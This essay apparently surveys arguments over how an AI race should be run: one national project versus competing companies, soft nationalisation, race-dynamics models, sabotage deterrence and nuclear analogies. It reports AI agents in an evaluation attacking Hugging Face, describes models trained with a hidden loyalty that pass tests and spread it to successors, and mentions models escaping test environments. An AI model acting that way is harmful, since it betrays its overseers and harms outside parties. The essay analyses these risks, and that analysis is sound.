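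Having several projects also adds a risk that doesn't depend on racing, because any of them could build a system that escapes control. If five projects each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one doing so would be almost 10%. In practice the risks wouldn't be independent, because companies use similar methods and copy each other, so the true difference between one project and five would be smaller. It is still a reason to prefer one project, particularly for people who think a single failure could be catastrophic.

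Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would probably be harmful on balance, because it would concentrate power. They are much more confident that the question is uncertain than they are in this answer. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) below 10%, but say that many people put it higher, and those people might accept more concentration of power in exchange for less racing. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

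They argue that a single project is not inevitable. There will be fewer developers as training gets more expensive, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and still cover their costs. (This ignores that competition usually lowers prices, which would reduce the total revenue.) Antitrust law also works against monopoly.

An intelligence explosion is the bigger threat to competition, since it could put one company far ahead of the rest. Among other remedies, Forethought proposes making the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the pace of growth Aschenbrenner describes, those rivals would be about a year behind. The rule limits the gap in compute rather than in months, so it would still apply if progress sped up. However, governments might not be able to enforce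 it against a company with a commanding lead.

### How one project could enable a coup

According to Forethought, a merged project would concentrate power for three reasons. It would have all the resources that rivals now divide, and no equally expert competitor to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. And it would be closer to the government, if only because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

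*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains where this could lead. Until now, nobody has been able to seize a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers, police and officials, and these people can refuse orders, leak the plan or go on strike. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection, even in an established democracy. The paper describes three ways a small group could exploit this.

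One risk is that a head of state or a military commander could gradually replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader. Each replacement could be presented as more efficient, until nobody's consent was needed to carry out an illegal order.

Another is to build in a secret loyalty. The head of an AI project, or a few senior staff, could train a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The armed forces might inspect the resulting systems, find nothing wrong and deploy them. The systems would act on their loyalty only when the plotters were ready.

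In the third way, which doesn't require disloyal machines, a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade the public and break into computers. They could build up power gradually, and might not need to break the law openly until nobody could stop them.

A single project would make misuse easier. Few outsiders would have the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in its systems, no competitor would have similarly powerful systems to resist it, and the project would face no commercial pressure to release what it built. The people best placed to misuse it would be its own leaders, the president and senior security officials, who would already be working together.

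The authors want AI projects to write and enforce rules that bar anyone, including their own leaders, from using their systems for a coup. They also recommend that projects audit models for secret loyalties and share powerful systems with several groups so that no one has exclusive access. They think governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Action Plan's arrangement for letting agencies choose among models would help a little with that last recommendation.

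A merged project could adopt most of these safeguards. It could also let private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But the project's leaders could reverse these policies, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its products to survive. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough, and hasn't found a convincing answer.

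The argument shows how a coup could happen, but not how likely one is. No historical case is closely comparable, and some versions require armed forces to give control of their weapons to systems they don't fully understand. An advocate of a government project can accept that the danger is real and still think a Chinese victory is more likely.

### Executives or officials

The obvious reply is Aschenbrenner's, that private executives would command the same systems with less to restrain them. *AI-Enabled Coups* partly supports this, because it includes the heads of AI companies among the people who might seize power. An AI system's secret loyalty would be just as dangerous if a chief executive had installed it.

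The reply is strongest if one company gets far ahead, because there would then be only one project in practice, and it would be privately owned. It is weaker if several companies stay close together, because each company's executives would then face rivals with comparable systems and a government that still controls the army and can prosecute them. A merged project would put the AI systems, the army and the power to prosecute under the same control. Courts and elections restrain governments, but they depend on officials who carry out rulings and soldiers who refuse illegal orders, and AI might replace both.

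In early 2026, the US Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, confronted Anthropic over the military use of AI, as The Cairo Review describes. Supporters of private development see a company that can refuse the military as an independent centre of power, of the kind that makes a coup harder. Opponents see unelected executives who can set limits on national defence. Both descriptions are fair, and which seems more worrying depends on whether one is more afraid of the state misusing its power or lacking it.

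### Gradual government control

The US government could also leave the companies in private hands and gradually take control of them, which some AI governance researchers call "soft nationalisation". They offer this mainly as a forecast. As AI becomes more important to national security, they expect the government to use whichever measures meet its immediate concern, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

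There are practical reasons to expect the race to stay with competing companies. Several of the leading developers belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and AI is integrated into the rest of their business. Buying these companies, or forcing them to separate their AI divisions, would be very expensive and would start years of legal and political fights. American politicians also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead, and would be reluctant to end that competition if something less drastic would work.

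Reporting rules and licences for large training runs are only some of the measures available. Others also have milder and stronger versions, most of which governments have used elsewhere:

- To monitor a company, officials could start by asking for reports and later station permanent inspectors inside it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.
- To influence its management, they could begin with advisers and end by choosing its directors. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives.
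- To control who uses the models, they could have companies check customers' identities, then draw up lists of permitted customers, and finally make a public agency the only distributor.

The government already has some of the necessary powers. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that a president can change export controls or invoke emergency economic powers without asking Congress, whereas nationalisation would need its approval. The emergency powers require an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, a phrase that has been interpreted broadly. The government could use them to stop a company from moving its money, equipment or model weights out of the country.

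Government ownership is also under discussion again. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and the press reported early talks between administration officials and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about giving the government equity or a share of profits. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both ideas. It calls equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, using the term more narrowly than it is used above, and thinks they share the dangers of outright state ownership.

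Soft nationalisation could keep the benefits of competition while giving the state some say over dangerous models. But it could also lose the main advantage that Hadshar and Davidson see in having several projects. Five companies aren't independent centres of power if the same president approves their training runs, chooses their directors and decides who may use their models. Inspectors who report to both Congress and the White House would threaten that independence less than directors whom the president can dismiss.

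### The companies' record in 2026

Supporters of private development have to show that companies can handle dangerous systems responsibly, and an incident in July 2026 tested this. During an evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

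OpenAI then slowed down. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after further incidents, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

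Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

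The change in policy is the best evidence for a government project, because it matches Aschenbrenner's prediction that a company wouldn't stop alone for fear of losing ground. Under the new policy, the company no longer promises to stop in a close race, when rushing is most likely. But a national project with a small lead over China would have the same reason not to stop. A merger would move the problem from companies to countries, and would solve it only if the American lead were large.

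OpenAI's pauses show that private developers sometimes stop valuable work without a government order, even during intense competition. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company, and the first pause was short and didn't prevent more trouble. Advocates of a government project can reasonably say that the decision shouldn't have been OpenAI's to make.

The attack itself is weaker evidence about ownership, because government researchers would have the same difficulty controlling agents that nobody fully understands. A sealed facility might, however, have kept the agents away from outside targets. It helped in this case that several independent organisations were involved. Hugging Face had no reason to keep quiet about the attack, and METR could investigate and publish its own account. In a classified project, officials could have kept much of this secret.

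Competition also produced at least one improvement. In September Amodei called for the whole field to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Hadshar and Davidson hoped for this kind of competition over safety. But both promises are voluntary, like the one Anthropic withdrew in February.

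## The case against racing

Aschenbrenner and the White House both want the United States to win the race with China, though they disagree about who should run the American effort. Other writers think the race itself is the danger. They argue that racing would threaten the winner as well as the loser, that rivals would sabotage any serious bid for dominance, and that governments could agree to limit AI development or to share it.

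### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do. Coming second would be tolerable if the advantage weren't decisive, and no rival would be racing if governments didn't think this way. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both assumptions should expect a race to end badly.

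Suppose Chinese leaders see an American project nearing completion and believe it will neutralise their nuclear deterrent. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories might then look safer than waiting, even if it risked a larger war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
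- The United States hides the project. This would be very hard, given the buildings, electricity and people involved.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States doesn't have the lead that it hoped to spend on safety.

If the project survives, its owners still have to control what they build. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that made it. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match slow progress or intervene in time. But a sudden jump also makes control hardest, since methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and there is little time to develop new ones.

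Even a controllable superintelligence would give its operators the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, creating the danger of a coup that Forethought describes. Katzke and Futerman add that a project built quickly and in secret would leave the public little chance to set limits on it.

The war argument is the weak point, because belief in superintelligence comes in degrees. A government might think AI important enough to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on without being sure enough to bomb a nuclear-armed country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but have doubts about this step. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, and find it hard to imagine a state starting a war over apparently harmless activity.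 They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, which would put most of the danger late in the race.

The "triple risk" in Rendall and colleagues' title is losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, while the third is new and doesn't depend on what Beijing believes. They cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that current systems break rules in pursuit of a goal. The attack shows that control can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often a much more capable system would escape it.

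Supporters of racing reply that faster progress helps safety, because it gives researchers better systems to study and eventually AI systems that can do safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before the next replaces it. Many safety tests are also useless unless someone can stop development when the results are bad. And some protection has to come from laws and treaties, which better AI can't speed up very much.

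### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). It has four ingredients:

- Each team has a capability, x.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. This is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins.
- Precautions cost speed, so the team with the highest x − s wins.
- Enmity, e, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

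Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. In the safest equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice, the winner's safety level is

s = Δ / e

or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The leader would lose if it were more careful. If it chose a level of 0.6, for example, the follower could win by dropping its own level to just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower would undercut the leader. If the leader chooses 0.4, the follower has to drop to just under 0.2 to win, and losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by undercutting.

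| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Some of this supports the case for racing. Doubling the lead reduces the danger as much as halving the enmity does, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's argument for getting well ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, which is a reason to merge domestic developers.

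But a national project could change the enmity as well as the lead. If it raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also frightened the other country and raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 70%. And if both countries accelerated equally, the lead wouldn't grow.

The model is too simple to produce real probabilities. It assumes that teams know exactly how much safety their precautions provide, that every precaution slows them down, and that they can't negotiate or inspect each other. One result is still useful as a warning. In the model, the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, so openness about progress could make a race worse if nothing limits the race itself.

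### How much trust restraint requires

Racers tend to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

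If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma more gradually. They start with the racers' payoffs and revise them after each stage of their argument:

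| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Complete certainty |
| Cooperation reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 1/3 |

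They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the last column, which follows from the exact numbers, is just an illustration. Even at the third stage, where they say racing stops being the dominant strategy, it never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races. Judging from the order alone, only the final stage gives either side a positive reason for restraint. That stage assumes that cooperation can work, which a racer who thinks no agreement with China would hold has no reason to accept.

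In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. If they don't, they see a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad. They therefore build it, despite the danger to humanity. Inspections that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision. The example leaves out the risk of war, which would also reverse the decision if building superintelligence raised it by more than about 10 percentage points.

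*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung co-wrote that paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the triple-risk paper, so the three are not independent support for the same conclusion.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely less on trust in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think rivals would disable any project that seemed likely to bring one state dominance. Rivals would have reason to intervene whether or not the project's owners could control the AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would put every other state at the owners' mercy. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers,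 and argues that it already exists.

Their example of how a conflict might escalate has five levels:

1. Espionage against developers' messages, personal devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, quietly spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
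5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make these levels clear to one another and build large data centres away from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that is only serving ordinary customers.

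Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that satellites would spot the compound and that above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. A large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and excluding them would drive talent abroad. Above all, the plan assumes that China would do nothing while facing either American domination or an accident that killed everyone.

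"Superintelligence Strategy" is also skeptical of a voluntary moratorium. It argues that militaries want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a halt, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It instead favors having the superpowers compete in making chips and drones while the threat of sabotage holds back superintelligence.

### Whether sabotage would work

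A saboteur first has to know what to attack. Satellite images can reveal a gigawatt data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to automate AI research. Spies might find out, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that one unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, the workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A secure government project would be harder to penetrate. A mistake about the target could be disastrous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced system there.

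The attacker also has to act in time. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which AI researchers compress ten years of progress into one. A month-old intelligence report would then miss ten months of progress at the usual pace. Destroying the data centre wouldn't help much if copies of the weights existed elsewhere. The attacker would therefore need to strike before an intelligence explosion was well under way, when it had the least evidence that one was coming.

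Hacking may not do enough damage. Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, was malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, but it delayed Iran's programme without ending it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very damaging, precisely targeted cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. A project might be even harder to disrupt if it had many AI agents looking for flaws in its own software.

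If hacking failed, the deterrent would depend on missiles. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state enforcing MAIM would have to strike a nuclear-armed country first, over a research project whose danger is disputed. Its rival might not believe the threat and might carry on until the threatening state felt it had to act. The two governments also need to have the same fears. If one thinks superintelligence is decades away, it won't understand why its data centres are in danger.

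Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could still slow a race for a while, but not indefinitely, because better algorithms and training spread over many sites would eventually leave no large targets. Hendrycks and colleagues also regard the standoff as temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

If governments were unwilling to attack a nuclear power's data centres, MAIM would not work as a deterrent, and much of Katzke and Futerman's argument about war would fail. The danger of losing control of AI would remain, and countries would have less reason to avoid that risk.

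### One project for several countries

Another way to avoid a race is to have the competitors build AGI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits of its work and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. The ban wouldn't cover narrow AI systems, which are built for particular tasks. The proposal doesn't explain how to get governments to agree to the ban.

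MAGIC would need to verify that nobody else was doing a forbidden training run, which means tracking large stocks of chips in every country, including those that hadn't joined. Members would also have to check that no one inside the consortium was copying the weights or giving the system a secret loyalty. If MAGIC worked, it would end the race, but it would also be an extreme case of the concentrated power that Forethought worries about.

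Forethought has suggested a looser arrangement based on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to build a global communications satellite network. Members voted according to their investment shares, and the United States began with a majority. Intelsat shows that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and that the leading country can accept partners while keeping most of its influence.

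Partners in an AGI version of Intelsat would need to verify that each member was contributing its promised chips and money, that none was running a rival project, and that the leading member was following the same rules as the others. This is easier than policing the whole world. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik. An AGI project that similarly went ahead without China would end competition among allies but strengthen their side in the race with China. It would answer the case against racing only if China joined or accepted matching limits.

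### A verified slowdown

Governments could instead keep their projects separate and agree on limits. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is so rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they expose its military secrets. This is easiest when inspectors can tell the forbidden technology from civilian products and the economy doesn't depend on that technology.

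AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could pass, because building it would take the largest data centres and nobody relies on it yet. That seems optimistic, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and their next commercial model may be a step towards it. So inspectors would have to judge what a training run was for, or the agreement would have to restrict commercial models too.

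A limit on training compute would be easier to check, but it would weaken with time. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Aschenbrenner estimates, a fixed limit would allow about a hundred times as much effective compute after four years. To prevent this, governments would have to cut the limit by about two-thirds every year. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites, because a run that first needed 100,000 chips would need about 1,000 four years later. Algorithms might improve more slowly if the agreement also restricted large experiments, but Rendall and colleagues expect widely available hardware to be enough for superintelligence in the long run. A slowdown of this kind could last years, but probably not decades.

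Calls for a slower pace became more prominent in 2026, with the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July and Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Besides the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, Amodei proposed coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally, according to ANI. Each step would require different information:

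- Evaluators would need to see training runs, test results and the models that a company uses for its own research. Otherwise a company could delay its public releases while speeding up internally.
- Companies coordinating their pace would need comparable figures from one another, such as the compute they use and how much of their research AI does. They might also need government approval, because competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law.
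- Governments would need similar information from foreign developers, some of whom also work for the armed forces.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed to coordinating its pace with competitors, and the United States and China have so far agreed to talks but not to any limits.

Countries can cooperate in some ways without inspections. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research is much easier to agree on than a moratorium, but it wouldn't slow anyone down, and it helps only if developers take the time to use what they learn.

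### If only one side pauses

The main reply from supporters of racing is that a country that pauses alone hands the lead to its rival. This is right if the rival will keep racing whatever happens, is close enough to overtake during the pause, and would gain a decisive advantage by doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because there is little evidence that China is racing now, and partly because American racing could prompt it to start.

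The reply is weaker against a short pause by a country with a long lead. Aschenbrenner's own plan relies on such a pause. A pause would also slow a rival that keeps up mostly by copying or stealing the leader's methods, since it would run out of new ones to take, but not a rival with enough chips and ideas of its own.

Suppose a pause reduced the risk of the United States losing control of its AI from 10% to 6%, but raised the chance of China building AGI first from 5% to 7%. A government that considered the two outcomes equally bad should pause. If China were so close that a pause would raise its chance to 30%, the same government should keep racing. These numbers are invented, but both sides of the argument need estimates of the real probabilities, and nobody has good ones.

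Rendall and colleagues point out that racing for a lead in order to pause later works only if the United States reaches superintelligence without provoking a war and its leaders then want to use their lead to improve safety. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. If a government wouldn't accept a delay while comfortably ahead, it is unlikely to accept one when it is about to win.

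The reply doesn't apply to a pause that binds both countries, as long as each can catch the other cheating before falling too far behind. If a secret project needed a year to gain a decisive lead and inspectors could find it within three months, the honest side would still have time to respond. But if an intelligence explosion produced that lead in only three months, the same inspections would come too late.

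## The case that there is no such race to win

Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence while accepting that the winner might gain a decisive advantage. Other writers doubt there is anything to win. Some expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did. Others take superintelligence seriously but see little sign that two governments are competing to build it.

### No finish line

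The race to the Moon had a clear end because everyone could see whether an astronaut had landed. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* argues that AGI may arrive gradually, with each advance building on the last, and that treating it as a final destination is an oversimplification. Definitions of AGI also differ so widely that two governments might not agree that the race was over.

Supporters of racing can answer that the label "AGI" doesn't matter, because for them the finish line is the start of an intelligence explosion that leaves every other developer behind. The argument that there is no finish line therefore holds only if progress stays gradual, and the best reasons to expect that come from the history of earlier technologies.

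### Adoption and national power

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that countries rise by widely adopting general-purpose technologies, rather than by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits, as many people assume. These technologies, such as electricity and computers, are useful almost everywhere, but they make a country much richer only after firms in many industries have adopted them, which takes decades. The countries that gain most have plenty of ordinary engineers and good links between universities and industry, and they don't need to have the first or the best inventors.

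One of Ding's cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy, even though Germany looked like the technological leader. German firms dominated synthetic dyes, and German universities trained excellent chemists. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools. American manufacturers used specialised machines to cut standard, interchangeable parts, and the methods spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Technical schools trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and common standards for parts such as screws helped the methods spread between factories.

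Breadth can matter more than leadership. In a hypothetical example, a country that doubles the output of an industry worth 2% of its economy gains 2%, while one that raises productivity by 10% across half its economy gains 5%.

If AI follows this pattern, a secret government project would neglect the most important task, which is getting firms, hospitals and public agencies to use AI well. China's government seems to be concentrating on that task. The Wire China describes the government's AI+ Initiative to promote adoption and reports no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. The White House also wants faster adoption, but it still calls the contest a race. Under Ding's theory, countries would still compete, but over adoption.

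It also rests on a small number of industrial revolutions. It explains economic strength over decades, but is much less informative about a technology that might produce a decisive weapon within months. Even Germany's narrow lead in chemistry mattered in wartime, because synthetic ammonia let the country keep making explosives after the British blockade cut off imported nitrates.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't deny that AI could transform the economy. They treat inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps. Better models can arrive every few months while adoption takes decades, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories needed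 about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors. Many owners began by replacing one large steam engine with one large motor, and the big gains came only when they redesigned the factory.

On this view, a six-month lead in models is a small advantage when customers need years to make use of them. But Aschenbrenner expects AI to become more like a remote employee, whom a company could hire without redesigning anything. A developer that automates its own research also doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to change, so an intelligence explosion could happen inside a few companies while everyone else was still learning to use last year's models.

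### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The idea of a national project takes its name from the effort to build the atomic bomb, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has made the comparison officially, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) examines how far the comparison holds and finds it useful, up to a point, on the question of who gives the order.

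An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. The comparison rightly draws attention to how much depends on a few individuals. But a missile kills within half an hour of the order, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons also notes that members of Congress have tried to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first. Those attempts should worry supporters of a government AI project, because moving the decision from a chief executive to the president would still leave it to one person.

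Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, adds several differences:

- Inspectors can track nuclear materials much more easily than the components of AI. The gap is narrower for the largest training runs, which need huge data centres, than for the use of a finished model.
- States built nuclear weapons and still control them closely. Private companies build most AI, for commercial reasons, and move faster than governments can regulate.
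- Nuclear technology has a limited range of uses. AI is entering almost every industry, so restricting it costs much more.
- The bombing of Japan frightened governments into acting. AI has had no such moment, and incidents in which models escaped their test environments remain remote from most people's lives.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that governments do not yet impose the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That counts against the claim that a nuclear-style race is already under way, but it doesn't show that one won't start.

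The critics disagree about how the analogy with the nuclear arms race misleads. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security research centre CISAC, warns that the analogy encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the Cold War. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks historical comparisons are too comforting, because people remember that governments managed the nuclear arms race and that the West won, so even a comparison that sounds frightening implies a good outcome.

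Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, defends the comparison for a different purpose, to explain why people keep building something they think could destroy civilisation. He finds that the bomb's makers gave reasons much like those AI developers give today. This is compatible with most of the criticism, because developers may think like the Manhattan Project's scientists even if AI is nothing like a bomb.

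### The German bomb

Dario Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, according to Minval Politika. Szilard is an awkward model because he helped start the Manhattan Project out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, when Germany was not close to building one.

The fear was reasonable at first. *How the First Five Nuclear Powers Built Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*, by yawboadu, recounts that the Nazi government gathered a group of physicists, the Uranverein or "uranium club", to begin weapons research in 1939, and that the army took over after the invasion of Poland. But early in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the work. German physicists carried on with a modest reactor programme. The United States set up the Manhattan Project that year, and many of its scientists believed they were behind Germany.

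In late 1944, Allied investigators found out how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilard and about seventy other scientists petitioned for restraint in using the bomb against Japan, and the United States dropped two in August.

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on this history, concludes that experts should check that they really are in a race and be careful when someone insists on secrecy. It also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the research organisation RAND when American officials feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that didn't exist.

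Secrecy also helped start a real competition. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American, British and German physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that their governments were building bombs and wrote to Stalin, who authorised a Soviet programme. Spies later gave it detailed American designs, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

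The German case shows that people can badly overestimate a rival and that a project can outlive its reason for existing, but it doesn't show that starting the project was a mistake. Germany had uranium, excellent physicists and a programme, and nobody in Washington could be sure how that programme was going. An American government that waited for proof would have gambled on Hitler's scientists failing. Someone who thinks China might build a decisive weapon can use the same precedent to argue for starting early.

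### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States once ran a large government programme to build thinking machines in response to a foreign rival. In the early 1980s, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a government effort to create intelligent computers. American officials saw a threat to their technological dominance, much as they had after Sputnik, and in 1983 the Defense Department began the Strategic Computing Initiative. The initiative spent about $1 billion over ten years.

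The programme aimed to build a machine that would run ten billion instructions a second and, as the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put it, "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". Companies and universities were to develop chips, software and applications separately, then combine them in one system. By 1985 the programme was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions.

The parts never came together as planned, which insiders blamed on poor integration, organisation and communication. In 1987 a new manager, Jack Schwarz, cut AI research deeply because he didn't think AI was the next big technology. Japan's project ended a few years later without producing the machines that had alarmed Washington.

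The American spending still brought benefits. The programme's self-driving vehicles led to much of the later work on autonomous cars. Its logistics planner, DART, entered service in 1991, and by 1995 it had reportedly saved as much money as the Defense Department's research agency had spent on AI in thirty years. As one would expect from Ding's theory, these benefits came from practical tools, while the programme made no progress towards the grand goal that had justified it.

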